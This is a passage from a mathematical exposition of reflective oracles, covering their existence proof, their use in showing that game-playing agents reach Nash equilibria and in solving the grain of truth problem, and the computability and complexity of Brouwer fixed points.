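By the infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem, F has a fixed point. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, describe the proof as non-constructive and say it uses the axiom of choice. The proof can avoid the axiom because there are only countably many coordinates, so a fixed rule, such as always taking the smallest available number, can make all the selections. The proof still gives no procedure for finding the oracle, although Leike and colleagues show that some reflective oracle is limit computable.

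### From the fixed point to an oracle

Given a fixed point (query, eval), let O answer 1 to (M, p) with probability query(M, p). Because the rules only relate each program to its next step, we still have to show that eval(M) is the true probability that M outputs 1 when run with this O.

The proof shows by induction that for every program M and every number of steps T,

P(M outputs 1 within T steps) ≤ eval(M) ≤ 1 − P(M outputs 0 within T steps).

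For T = 0, the bounds only mean that eval(M) is between 0 and 1. Suppose they hold for every program at T steps. If the first step of M is a coin flip or a call to O, it leads to N or N′ with certain probabilities. At a fixed point, eval(M) is the average of eval(N) and eval(N′), weighted by these probabilities. The chance that M outputs 1 within T + 1 steps is the same weighted average of the chances for N and N′ within T steps, so the lower bound holds for T + 1, and so does the upper bound. Programs that start with an ordinary step or a halt are easy to check. The averaging relies on each call being independent of earlier ones. If O had to repeat its earlier answers, N's behavior would depend on which calls M had already made.

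Letting T grow gives

P(M outputs 1) ≤ eval(M) ≤ 1 − P(M outputs 0).

If M halts with probability 1 and outputs 0 or 1, the two bounds are equal, so eval(M) is the true probability that M outputs 1. The rule for query then becomes the two conditions in the definition, so O is reflective.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove slightly more. For any set R of queries and any choice of answers to the queries outside R, some oracle gives those answers and satisfies the two conditions on R. The proof is the same, except that query′ must use the chosen answers outside R.

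This result shows that all three values for the copying program are possible. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, by Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor, gives the general argument. The copying program queries O only about itself, so we can choose x = 0, 1/2 or 1, fix the answers to all queries about this program accordingly, and let R contain the queries about every other program. The new oracle satisfies the conditions on R. It also satisfies them for the copying program, because that program still receives the answers we fixed and so behaves as planned.

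### Programs that may never halt

If M can run forever, the bounds on eval(M) allow a range of values. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise enters a loop. In the simplest loop, a program N turns into itself at every step. The rule for N is then eval(N) = eval(N), so eval(N) can be any number c from 0 to 1. Then eval(M) = 0.3 + 0.2c, which can be anything from 0.3 to 0.5.

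Whether a program halts may also depend on the oracle. Suppose a program repeats the query (A, 1/2) about the coin-flipping program until the answer is 1, and then outputs 1. If O answers 1 with probability x > 0, the program eventually outputs 1 with probability 1, but if x = 0, it never halts. Its true output probability is therefore discontinuous in the oracle at x = 0. Its eval e satisfies e = (1 − x)e + x, which gives e = 1 if x > 0 and allows any e if x = 0. The allowed values therefore fill the jump, as they do at a tie.

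To cover programs that may not halt, Fallenstein and colleagues strengthen the condition for answering 0. O must answer 0 to (M, p) whenever M outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p. In the example with probabilities 0.3 and 0.5, O must answer 1 at thresholds below 0.3 and 0 at thresholds above 0.5. Later papers differ on what may happen in between:

- Leike and colleagues let O answer however it likes at each threshold in the gap, so it could answer 0 at 0.35 and 1 at 0.45.
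- *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* and Kusum require a single cutoff q for each program, with P(M outputs 1) ≤ q ≤ 1 − P(M outputs 0). O answers 1 if p < q and 0 if p > q, and may randomize only at p = q.

The fixed-point proof gives the stronger version with a single cutoff, because q = eval(M) works.

A reflective oracle O can turn any program M that might run forever into one that halts. *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* (Eisenstat, 2017) does this with a bisection that never runs M. The new program starts with the interval from 0 to 1, queries O about M at the midpoint, and flips a fair coin. On heads it outputs O's answer and halts. On tails it keeps the upper half of the interval if the answer was 1 and the lower half if it was 0, then repeats. If the cutoff is 0.3, the answers are 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, ..., which are the binary digits of 0.3.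 The new program therefore outputs 1 with probability 1/4 + 1/32 + 1/64 + ⋯ = 0.3. It halts with probability 1, after two rounds on average.

Applying this conversion to every program gives a list containing every oracle program that always halts with output 0 or 1. Ordinary programs can't have such a list, because a program that took a number n and output the opposite of what the n-th program outputs on n would differ from every program on the list. With a reflective oracle, this program is on the list, say as number i, and on input i it outputs 1 with probability 1/2.

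Because the value c for a loop is free, any real number from 0 to 1 is the loop's cutoff for some reflective oracle, and a program can find that number's digits by bisection. An oracle can therefore contain information that no ordinary program could compute and that is unrelated to what programs do. Wyeth and colleagues conclude that every probability distribution over infinite sequences is computable with some reflective oracle. No single oracle works for all of them, because there are only countably many programs.

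*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* objects to these arbitrary values for a related reason. A universal predictor averages the predictions of all programs, and with a reflective oracle this average includes arbitrary predictions for programs that never produce an output. The paper acknowledges that this does little harm if the true environment always produces an output, since the predictor still converges to accurate predictions. It also proposes a different oracle, which answers questions about the predictor's own probabilities and leaves out programs that don't produce an output. But this oracle requires all agents to share one prior, and each program must set a limit on its oracle calls for each output bit before making any of them. The limit is needed because the existence proof requires output probabilities to depend continuously on the oracle, and this would fail for a program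 that repeats a query until the answer is 1.

### Why Brouwer's theorem does not apply directly

The rules for eval′ define a continuous function if we choose a fixed value, such as 0, for outputs other than 0 and 1. Only the rule for query′ prevents us from using Brouwer's theorem. To turn that rule into a function, we would have to choose one answer for ties, and the function would still jump there. Choosing 1/2 works for the original liar, but the liar with threshold 0.7 needs an answer of 0.3, so no single choice works for all programs.

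We can smooth the jump, as traders do in logical induction. Choose a small ε > 0 and let

query′(M, p) = max(0, min(1, 1/2 + (eval(M) − p)/(2ε))).

The oracle now answers 1 if eval(M) is at least p + ε and 0 if it is at most p − ε. In between, it answers randomly, and the probability of answering 1 rises linearly with eval(M). The whole map is continuous, and Brouwer's theorem extends to [0, 1]^ℕ by the same reduction to finite cubes as Kakutani's, so the map has a fixed point. The resulting oracle is approximately reflective. It is certain to answer correctly when a program's output probability differs from p by at least ε, but it may be wrong when the difference is smaller.

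For the liar with threshold 0.7 and ε = 0.01, the smoothed oracle answers 1 with probability x, where x = 1/2 + 50 × (0.3 − x). This gives x ≈ 0.304, so the program outputs 1 with probability about 0.696. That is below 0.7, so the correct answer is 0, but the oracle answers 1 about 30 percent of the time. With an exactly reflective oracle, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.7, so neither answer is wrong. An agent that used the smoothed oracle to compare two actions might choose the worse one, but only if their expected payoffs were nearly equal.

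To get exact reflection from the smoothed rule, we take a fixed point for each of ε = 1, 1/2, 1/3, .... By compactness, some subsequence converges. If eval(M) > p in the limit, then for all small enough ε in the subsequence, the smoothed value of eval(M) is above p + ε, so the answer is 1 and stays 1 in the limit. The same argument works for eval(M) < p. Exact reflection therefore follows from Brouwer's theorem and a limit, as Kakutani's theorem itself does.

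Another option is to drop the thresholds, since the jump comes from requiring a sharp comparison. Suppose O takes only a program M and answers 1 with the same probability that M outputs 1. Then query′(M) = eval(M), which is continuous, so Brouwer's theorem gives an exact solution. The solution for the liar is still 1/2, but for a program that copies the answer, every x from 0 to 1 is now a solution. With such an oracle, a program can sample another program's output without an infinite regress, but it can't compare a probability with 0.7 exactly. The closer the probability is to 0.7, the more samples the comparison needs, and at exactly 0.7 no number of samples is enough.

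Eisenstat shows that reflective oracles also imply Brouwer's theorem. Let h be a continuous function from [0, 1] to itself, and suppose programs can also consult a table that describes h. The proof that a reflective oracle exists still works with this addition. A program can then use the oracle O to estimate its own probability e of outputting 1, as precisely as necessary, and output 1 with probability h(e). Since e is the probability that it outputs 1, e = h(e). For an m-dimensional cube, the same argument uses m programs that query O about each other. Eisenstat points out that this is circular as a proof of Brouwer's theorem, because the oracle's existence was proved with Kakutani's theorem. But it shows that any proof of the existence of reflective oracles that still works when such tables are added must be strong enough to yield Brouwer's theorem.

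### More than two possible outputs

An agent may have more than two actions, and a prediction may concern more than two outcomes. Wyeth and colleagues therefore define reflective oracles for programs whose outputs come from any finite alphabet. A query now consists of a program M, an input, a threshold p and a symbol a, and it asks whether M outputs a on that input with probability above p. For each program and input there must be cutoffs q(a), one for each symbol, such that:

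- The cutoffs add up to 1.
- Each q(a) is at least the probability that M outputs a.
- O answers 1 to the query about a if p < q(a), and 0 if p > q(a).

With two symbols, this is the definition with a single cutoff, because q(0) = 1 − q(1). With three or more, if the cutoffs were not required to add up to 1, a program that never halts could have a cutoff of 0.9 for each of three symbols, which is not a probability distribution. Under the new definition, a program that outputs a with probability 0.5, b with probability 0.2 and otherwise runs forever might have the cutoffs 0.6 for a, 0.3 for b and 0.1 for c. The 0.3 probability of running forever is divided among the symbols, so an agent can use the cutoffs as an ordinary prediction.

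The existence proof needs only one substantial change. The value eval(M) is now a list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1, which is a point of a simplex, instead of a number in [0, 1]. The simplex is compact and convex, so the rules for coin flips and oracle calls, which take weighted averages, still produce allowed values. The closed-graph argument works for each symbol separately.

Wyeth and colleagues also allow several alphabets at once, because players may have different sets of actions and their observations may use other symbols. They use a single oracle for all the alphabets and require the cutoffs to add up to 1 within each alphabet. Separate oracles would not work, because each would have to answer questions about programs that call the others. If a program outputs a symbol from the wrong alphabet, the oracle treats the program as if it had not halted and divides the probability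 of that output among the symbols of the right alphabet.

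## What reflective oracles prove about games and agents

An agent with a reflective oracle can choose the better of two actions with a single query, even when the outcome depends on other agents that use the same oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that such agents play Nash equilibria. Later papers extend the result to agents that have to learn what the others will do.

### Choosing an action with one query

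Suppose an agent can take action 0 or action 1. Let W(a) be a program that simulates the agent's world after action a and returns the outcome. W may flip coins, call the oracle O and run other agents. If the agent is unsure which world it is in, W can first draw one of the agent's hypotheses at random. A utility function u gives each outcome a rational value from 0 to 1.

Estimating the average utility of W(a) by running it could start an endless loop of mutual simulation. Instead, let E be a program that runs W(0) and W(1) once each and then outputs 1 with probability

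(u(W(1)) − u(W(0)) + 1)/2

and 0 otherwise. The agent is the program A = O(E, 1/2), which takes whichever action the oracle returns.

E outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. A reflective oracle must therefore return 1 when action 1 is better and 0 when action 0 is better, and it may return either when the two are equally good. So the agent always takes a best action. It also always halts, because it makes only one oracle call, so other programs can safely run it.

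For example, suppose action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, with utilities 1 and 0.75. Then E outputs 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle returns 0 and the agent gets $20. An agent with more than two actions can compare the first two, then compare the winner with the third, and so on.

W(a) changes only the agent's own action and holds everything else fixed, including the other agents' choices. This makes A a causal decision theorist, an agent that judges an action only by what it causes.

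### Matching Pennies

Let 1 stand for heads and 0 for tails, and let winning be worth 1 and losing 0. Two agents of this kind play heads with probabilities x and y. The first player wins with probability y if it plays heads and 1 − y if it plays tails, so its program E₁ outputs 1 with probability (y − (1 − y) + 1)/2 = y. The second player wins when the choices differ, so E₂ outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

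The oracle's answers must therefore make the first player play heads if y > 1/2 and tails if y < 1/2, and make the second play heads if x < 1/2 and tails if x > 1/2. These are the best responses from Nash's proof, so the only solution is again x = y = 1/2.

Neither player flips a coin. All the randomness comes from the oracle's answers to two queries that are exactly at their thresholds.

Fallenstein and colleagues compare this with self-ratification, which James Joyce and Allan Gibbard discuss. An action ratifies itself if it still looks best once the agent learns that it will take that action. Choosing heads against an accurate predictor does not ratify itself, because if the first player will choose heads, the second will choose tails. Randomizing equally between heads and tails does ratify itself.

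### Reflection and equilibrium are the same condition

The argument works for any number of players with two options each. Let sᵢ be the probability that player i takes action 1, and let gᵢ be the expected gain from taking action 1 instead of 0, given the other players' probabilities. Then Eᵢ outputs 1 with probability (gᵢ + 1)/2. The oracle is reflective on the query (Eᵢ, 1/2) if and only if

- sᵢ = 1 when gᵢ > 0, and
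- sᵢ = 0 when gᵢ < 0.

These two conditions also define a best response. The players' probabilities therefore form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle is reflective on all the queries (Eᵢ, 1/2). Separate oracle calls are independent, so the players' choices are too, as a Nash equilibrium requires.

Every equilibrium of a game with a fixed table of rational payoffs can arise in this way. Given an equilibrium, we set the oracle's answers to the queries (Eᵢ, 1/2) to the equilibrium probabilities. The stronger existence result from the previous section then supplies answers to all other queries. The resulting oracle is also reflective on the players' queries because the probabilities form an equilibrium.

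These equilibria may be bad for everyone. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. Defecting always earns a player 1 point more than cooperating, or 1/3 after we scale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. If action 1 is defecting, each E outputs 1 with probability 2/3, so both players defect under every reflective oracle.

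### Turning queries into a game

Fallenstein and colleagues also go in the other direction, from equilibria to oracles. They start with a finite set of n queries that is closed, meaning that the programs in it query the oracle only about members of the set. If each program makes at most B calls, they can construct a game with n(2B + 1) players, each with two options, whose equilibria give oracles that are reflective on the set.

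Each query (M, p) has one main player, and the oracle answers 1 with the same probability that this player chooses option 1. Option 0 has utility p, and the expected utility of option 1 is the probability that M outputs 1. The main player therefore chooses 1 if that probability is above p and 0 if it is below p, as reflection requires.

M may use several independent answers to one query, but a player makes only one choice per game. For example, if each answer is 1 with probability x, a program that makes the same query twice and outputs 1 only when both answers are 1 does so with probability x². Each main player therefore has B copies, which choose independently with the same probability x. Another B auxiliary players, one for each copy, give the copies an incentive to match the main player's probability.

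For the liar program M = 1 − O(M, 1/2), there is one query and one call, so the game has three players.

| Player | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Main | for option 0, always 1/2; for option 1, 1 if the copy chooses 0, otherwise 0 |
| Copy | 1 if it matches the auxiliary player, otherwise 0 |
| Auxiliary | 1 if it matches the main player and the copy does not, otherwise 0 |

Let x and c be the probabilities that the main player and the copy choose 1. The auxiliary player expects (1 − x)c from choosing 0 and x(1 − c) from choosing 1, so it chooses 0 if c > x and 1 if c < x. The copy follows the auxiliary player, so c > x would imply c = 0, and c < x would imply c = 1. Both are contradictions because x is between 0 and 1, so every equilibrium has c = x.

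The main player now expects 1 − x from option 1 and 1/2 from option 0. If x < 1/2, it would always choose 1, and if x > 1/2, it would always choose 0, so x = 1/2, which is the oracle's answer to the liar paradox.

The copy is necessary even here. If the main player's payoff depended on its own choice instead of the copy's, option 1 would yield 0 and option 0 would yield 1/2. The player would always choose 0, but with that answer the liar always outputs 1, so the oracle would be wrong.

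For sets of queries like these, Nash's theorem replaces the infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem. But the number of players grows quickly. Ten queries with up to three calls each need 70 players.

### The grain of truth problem

So far, each player's model of the world has contained the other players' actual programs. Players who do not know each other's programs have to learn from experience. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players of an infinitely repeated game who update their beliefs about each other by Bayes' rule and play best responses to those beliefs. They proved that play approaches a Nash equilibrium if each player initially gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, a condition known as a grain of truth.

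The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies such that players whose beliefs cover the set have best responses that also belong to it.

It is easy to find a small set of strategies such that a player who is sure the opponent uses one of them does best by using one too. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, one such set contains the strategies that cooperate until some step t, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. But Leike and colleagues point out that if tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is added, the set no longer contains the best responses.

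Adding the missing strategies one at a time does not help. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains, adding the first player's best response to the set changes the second player's beliefs, and its new best response may also be missing from the set. The set must be a fixed point of this process. The set of all strategies is one, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give every member positive probability.

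Leike and colleagues use the set of all strategies that programs can compute with one reflective oracle. It works for three reasons:

- **A program can list the set.** The bisection from the previous section turns every oracle program into one that always halts, so each strategy can have a positive prior weight.
- **Beliefs about the set belong to it.** A program with the oracle can compute the average of all the listed strategies, weighted by how well they have predicted the opponent so far.
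- **Best responses belong to it.** Players discount later rewards, so a program can estimate the value of each action as precisely as necessary by looking far enough ahead. No estimate can show that two actions are exactly tied, but the one-query method does not need to know. It builds a program that outputs 1 with probability (V(1) − V(0) + 1)/2, where V(a) is the value of action a, and asks the oracle whether this is above 1/2.

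The 2016 paper stated that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applied immediately, but it did not construct the set of strategies that the theorem needs or prove that the theorem's conditions hold. It also stated that each player must know that the others are Bayesian, which is unnecessary. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* corrects both points. It proves that in any computable infinitely repeated game, Bayesian players with suitable beliefs over that set of strategies eventually play close to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by switching strategies.

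The beliefs need care because priors that favour short programs often have weights that sum to less than 1 and that a program can only approximate from below. Wyeth and colleagues construct a program that reads its own source code, queries the oracle about its own completed probabilities, and uses those probabilities to update on the game so far.

In Matching Pennies, the players learn to randomize even though a Bayesian player always has a deterministic best response. This is possible because programs with the oracle typically cannot compute such a response.

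### Why earlier impossibility results do not apply

John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that, for many repeated games, no set of strategies can have four desirable properties at once. One of these properties is that for every randomized strategy in the set, the set also contains a deterministic strategy that uses only moves the randomized strategy plays with probability greater than some fixed ε.

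The oracle's set lacks this property. One strategy queries the oracle at step t to find whether the t-th program on the list is more likely to play 1 or 0, and then plays the opposite. Any deterministic strategy in the set is the t-th program for some t, and at that step the new strategy is certain to make the other move.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised a different problem in 2001. Suppose we add small random real numbers to the payoffs in Matching Pennies. Players randomize only when both actions have exactly equal value, which now has probability 0. If they do not randomize, either they fail to predict each other or at least one is not playing a best response.

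Wyeth and colleagues reply that their set is countable, so it does not allow arbitrary real perturbations. They add that the oracle assigns output probabilities to programs that never halt, and that these probabilities influence the players' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equal in value. This answers the mathematical objection, but also means that players randomize only because the oracle's probabilities produce exact ties.

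### When the players do not know the game

Bayesian players can fail to reach equilibrium if they do not know which game they are playing, even when their beliefs contain a grain of truth. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two players play Matching Pennies repeatedly. The first player repeats heads, heads, tails and the second always plays heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds. The first player could win every round by always playing heads, and the second could do so by repeating tails, tails, heads.

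Neither player switches, because each started out nearly certain that departing from its pattern would reduce its reward to 0 forever. Both correctly predict what will happen if they continue, but they never collect evidence about what would happen if they switched.

Thompson sampling solves this problem by adding exploration. The player draws a possible environment at random, with probabilities given by its current beliefs, and acts optimally for that environment for a while before drawing again. The true environment keeps a positive probability, so the player still draws it from time to time and acts optimally for it, even if its other hypotheses predict disaster. Leike and colleagues show that if all players use Thompson sampling in any computable game, the probability that each player's strategy is within ε of a best response tends to 1.

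This guarantee is weaker than the one for players who know each other's programs. Those players can act optimally after every possible history, while learners may be wrong about histories that never occur. The method also needs prior weights that sum to 1, because otherwise sampling from the prior might never produce an environment.

All these theorems assume that every player uses the same reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people, though they speculate that it may be reasonable for members of the same culture or for parts of a single mind.

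### Which equilibrium the oracle selects

Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road. Each chooses left (0) or right (1), and each gets 1 if they choose the same side and 0 if they crash. If the first driver chooses right with probability x and the second with probability y, then E₁ outputs 1 with probability y and E₂ outputs 1 with probability x. Reflective oracles can give x = y = 0, x = y = 1, or x = y = 1/2, in which case the drivers crash half the time.

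The drivers' programs and payoffs are the same in all three cases, so only the choice of oracle determines whether they crash. A shared oracle therefore acts partly as a convention, but the existence proof gives no reason to expect a good one.

One way to gain more control is to let the oracle draw all its answers together from a joint distribution. Reflection then requires any action the oracle recommends with positive probability to be best for the player who receives that recommendation. These distributions correspond to correlated equilibria, in which a shared signal such as a traffic light can coordinate the players.

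Unlike Nash equilibria, correlated equilibria form a convex set. For example, two drivers can use a shared coin toss to choose between "both left" and "both right". Let x and y be the drivers' probabilities of choosing right. Averaging the Nash equilibria x = y = 1/2 and x = y = 1 gives x = y = 3/4, which is not a Nash equilibrium because both drivers would rather choose right for certain.

If the payoffs depend continuously on a parameter θ, the correspondence from θ to the set of reflective distributions satisfies Kakutani's conditions. An agent's reasoning about how its policy affects the equilibrium could therefore be part of a larger fixed-point argument. This does not select an equilibrium, and the set of equilibria can still change suddenly with θ. For example, if "both left" pays each player 1, "both right" pays each θ, and mismatched choices pay 0, then "both right" is an equilibrium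 at θ = 0 but not at any θ below 0.

### Cooperative oracles

Programs with a reflective oracle do not have to maximize their own payoff. *reflective oracles and superationality* asks whether they could do better than a Nash equilibrium, and notes that a program needs only about log(1/δ) queries to estimate another's output probability to within δ. In *cooperative oracles introduction*, Garrabrant describes two players in a prisoner's dilemma who each cooperate with exactly the probability that the other does. Any shared probability x from 0 to 1 is then a fixed point. With the payoffs above, each player expects

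2x² + 3x(1 − x) + (1 − x)² = 1 + x,

so both do best at x = 1. A cooperative oracle is a reflective oracle that chooses such a point. It cannot make the payoff-maximizing agents of Fallenstein and colleagues cooperate, because for them mutual defection is the only fixed point.

The natural rule, choosing a Pareto optimum, fails because an oracle must serve all programs, and for every program there is another with the opposite utility function. A Pareto optimum is an outcome that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off. *Cooperative Oracles* illustrates the problem with a third player who has no moves and whose utility is minus the sum of the other two players' utilities. Any change that helps the first two hurts the third, so every outcome is Pareto optimal, including mutual defection.

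The proposed solution is a stratified version, which considers only the programs that a computation depends on. The two players never query the oracle about the third, so the third player's preferences do not count. Garrabrant finds this definition of dependence clumsy, since it depends on which queries a program makes instead of what function it computes. In an infinite chain of players, there may be no oracle that is optimal for everyone in this sense. Under a weaker definition, which also includes the limits of each player's optimal oracles, some oracle qualifies for every player.

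The existence proof finds a fixed point among the players' strategies, where each player's acceptable responses form a convex set. But the known way to turn this fixed point into an oracle requires each player's strategy to vary continuously with the others'. Best responses in Matching Pennies don't, because they jump when the opponent's probability of playing heads crosses 1/2.

The three-move program in the previous section shows that the oracle's freedom to answer either way at ties does not supply the missing convex sets. *Distributed Cooperation* gives a procedure that reaches a Pareto-optimal equilibrium in ordinary finite games.

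### Agents that treat their actions as evidence

An evidential decision theorist judges an action by the payoff it expects given that it takes that action. This creates another problem of choosing among fixed points. Suppose such an agent can take $5 or $10 and is certain to take $5. Its expected payoff given that it takes $10 is then undefined, because taking $10 has probability 0. An oracle may therefore rank $10 below $5, and the agent's choice of $5 is consistent with that ranking.

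One repair is to allow only oracles that are limits of oracles giving every possible answer with positive probability. Near the limit, the agent sometimes takes $10, so the comparison is well defined and favours $10. Kakutani's theorem again shows that such an oracle exists.

However, the repair can fail when we split a choice among three actions into two steps. Suppose a first agent either accepts a payoff of 0 or passes control to a second agent, which chooses between 1/2 and 1. The second may choose 1/2 because, in the approximations, the first is more likely to take 0 when the second takes 1. The probability that the first takes 0 goes to 0 in the limit, but this possibility still affects the second's choice.

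*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops a theory of learning agents that reason evidentially. Its agents predict their own actions along with their observations, so an agent can treat its choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose an agent in the prisoner's dilemma believes the other player will match its choice with probability s. It expects 2s from cooperating and s + 3(1 − s) = 3 − 2s from defecting, so it cooperates if s > 3/4. Two identical programs can therefore cooperate, while the causal agents defect.

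The paper proves that a prior favouring short descriptions always contains some such correlations, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. It also proves that when its agents share a reflective oracle, they converge to what it calls a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent plays nearly a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with other agents' actions. These beliefs may be wrong about actions the agent never takes, so an equilibrium based on the true correlations requires further conditions.

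With the paper's alternative oracle, which limits the number of calls, an agent may not be able to compute its best action exactly. The agents instead look a limited number of steps ahead and allow a small error. They still converge to a similar equilibrium if the number of steps grows without bound and the error shrinks to 0.

Looking a fixed number of steps ahead can fail no matter which oracle the agent uses. This matters for Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023 and which predicts its own future actions instead of planning far ahead. Wyeth and colleagues show that a reflective oracle lets such an agent have consistent beliefs about its own strategy. But *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* constructs a computable environment and a prior for which the agent never learns to play a best response, even though its beliefs contain a grain of truth.

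## What can be computed once existence is proved

The proofs so far show that suitable prices and oracles exist, but a reasoner that is itself a program also needs a way to find them. A program can compute the prices of a logical inductor. For a reflective oracle, it can only make guesses that eventually settle, and it cannot determine when they have settled. This difference depends on whether a program can check that an answer is good enough, not on whether the existence proof uses Brouwer's theorem or Kakutani's.

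### A computable map with no computable fixed point

A real number is computable if some program, given n, prints a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of it. A function f is computable if some program can approximate f(x) to any requested precision from approximations of x, and can work out in advance how precise those approximations must be.

Every computable function from [0, 1] to itself has a computable fixed point. Shioji and Tanaka (1988), in *Fixed Point Theory in Weak Second-Order Arithmetic*, prove this by cases. If some fraction is a fixed point, it is computable. Otherwise f(q) differs from q for every fraction q, so a program that computes f(q) precisely enough eventually determines which is larger. It can then repeatedly halve the interval, keeping the half where f(x) − x is positive at the left end and negative at the right. The proof does not give one method for all functions, because the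 comparison never ends at a fraction with f(q) = q, and no program can decide in advance which case applies.

In the plane, a continuous map may have no computable fixed point. A simple example is the map that moves every point halfway to some uncomputable point a, but no program can compute that map. Potgieter (2008), in *Computable counter-examples to the Brouwer fixed-point theorem*, reviews two better examples. In 1963 V. P. Orevkov found a map that a program can compute at every computable point of the square. It moves all of those points, but it has no continuous extension to the whole square. In 1985 Günter Baigger found a computable map of the whole square with no computable fixed point.

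Baigger's example can start from an infinite tree. The tree is built from a list of all programs that take no input. Its nodes are finite sequences of 0s and 1s, where the i-th entry is a guess at the output of program i. A sequence of length n belongs to the tree if none of the first n programs contradicts its guess within n steps. These sequences form a tree because any beginning of a sequence that meets this condition also meets it. The true outputs form an infinite branch, with arbitrary guesses for programs that output neither 0 nor 1. But no program can compute an infinite branch. If one could, some program d on the list would compute the branch's guess about d and output the opposite. Stephen Kleene published the first such tree in 1952.

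The construction gets from the tree to the square by reading each sequence as the binary digits of a number. When the sequence 0110 drops out of the tree, the construction covers the interval from 6/16 to 7/16, which contains the numbers whose digits begin with 0110. A program can print the digits of any computable number, so those digits eventually leave the tree, and one of the intervals covers the number. Numbers that come from infinite branches remain uncovered. Pairs of intervals give rectangles that cover every computable point of the square, but not the whole square.

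Baigger's map is the limit of a sequence of maps. The n-th map moves points well inside the region covered by the first n rectangles towards a target, the lowest point on the diagonal that these rectangles miss, and leaves all other points fixed. The next map smoothly turns the motion near the edge of this region towards the next target. Every computable point is eventually well inside the covered region, so the final map moves it. The targets converge to an uncomputable point, which the final map leaves fixed. The construction fails on an interval because a leftward motion cannot turn into a rightward one without passing through zero.

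### Weak König's lemma

Weak König's lemma is the principle that every infinite tree of finite 0–1 sequences has an infinite branch. The proof starts with the empty sequence and repeatedly adds a digit that leaves infinitely many continuations in the tree. A program cannot always carry out this construction, because it cannot always determine whether a digit leaves infinitely many continuations.

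Finding a fixed point in the plane is computably equivalent to finding an infinite branch of a tree. Potgieter builds the tree from the map by repeatedly cutting squares into four, starting with the whole square, and discarding a small square once a calculation shows that the map moves all its points. An infinite branch is a nested sequence of squares that shrinks to a fixed point. Brattka, Le Roux and colleagues (2012), in *Connected Choice and the Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem*, prove the equivalence for every dimension from two up. In one dimension, finding a fixed point is equivalent to the intermediate value theorem. Limiting how much the map can stretch distances does not make the problem easier, as long as the limit is a factor above 1.

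Reverse mathematics is the study of which axioms a theorem needs. Its usual base system, RCA₀, guarantees the existence of roughly only those infinite sets that a program can compute. Shioji and Tanaka show that RCA₀ proves Brouwer's theorem for an interval but not for a square. Over RCA₀, the theorem for a square is equivalent to weak König's lemma. That lemma is also enough to prove the theorem for continuous functions on [0, 1]^ℕ, so infinitely many coordinates require no stronger axiom.

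The earlier proofs of Brouwer's theorem assumed more than weak König's lemma because they chose convergent subsequences. Over RCA₀, the statement that every bounded sequence has a limit point is strictly stronger than that lemma. Shioji and Tanaka use finite coverings instead. If a function moved every point, finitely many small regions would cover the space, and the function would move points in each region by at least some fixed amount. It would then have no approximate fixed points, which contradicts the finite-dimensional argument.

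A program can still approach a branch of a computable tree by printing, at each stage n, the alphabetically first sequence of length n on the tree. As n grows, the first m digits can only move forward in alphabetical order, so they change fewer than 2ᵐ times and then stay the same. The branch is therefore limit computable, meaning that a program's guesses converge to it without any signal of when they are correct.

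### The cost of an approximate fixed point

A point that the map moves by at most 2⁻ⁿ is much easier to find than an exact fixed point. If the map is efficiently computable and does not stretch distances too much, some vertex of a fine enough subdivision is such a point, and a program can find it by checking every vertex. But dividing each side of the triangle into 2ⁿ parts gives 4ⁿ small triangles, or about 10³⁰ for n = 50. The walk through doors that finds a three-coloured triangle may also take exponentially many steps.

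Christos Papadimitriou defined the class PPAD in 1994 to describe problems of this kind. Its defining problem can be pictured as a huge network of one-way streets in which each junction has at most one street in and one street out. A short program lists any junction's neighbours. We know one junction with a street out but none in, and must find another junction where a route begins or ends. Following the streets from the known junction always leads to one, but the route may have exponentially many junctions. PPAD contains the search problems that we can efficiently translate into this one, and a problem in PPAD is PPAD-complete if we can efficiently translate every other problem in the class into it.

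Papadimitriou proved that finding approximate Brouwer fixed points in three dimensions is PPAD-complete, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved the same for the plane in 2006. Finding approximate Nash equilibria is also PPAD-complete. Most computer scientists expect that no polynomial-time algorithm solves these problems, but nobody has proved it. A proof would also show that P is not equal to NP.

### Why the market maker's search ends

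The market maker tests lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the day-n strategy T gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in every world. Such fractions exist near the fixed point, and Garrabrant and colleagues show that a program can carry out each test, so the search must end.

There are infinitely many worlds, but T's gain depends only on the truth values of the k sentences it trades, so the program has 2ᵏ cases to check. The largest of these gains is still continuous in the prices, so a single list of fractions can pass in every case. The program can evaluate T's formula exactly at any list of fractions, because the formula uses only arithmetic and maxima, and earlier prices are also fractions.

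For example, suppose T trades a single sentence and buys 1 − 2p² shares at price p. The fixed point is 1/√2, or about 0.7071, which is irrational. If the search tries fractions in order of their denominators, it stops as follows:

| Day | Largest gain allowed | First price that passes | Largest gain at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 2/3 | 0.037 |
| 6 | 0.0156 | 5/7 | 0.0146 |
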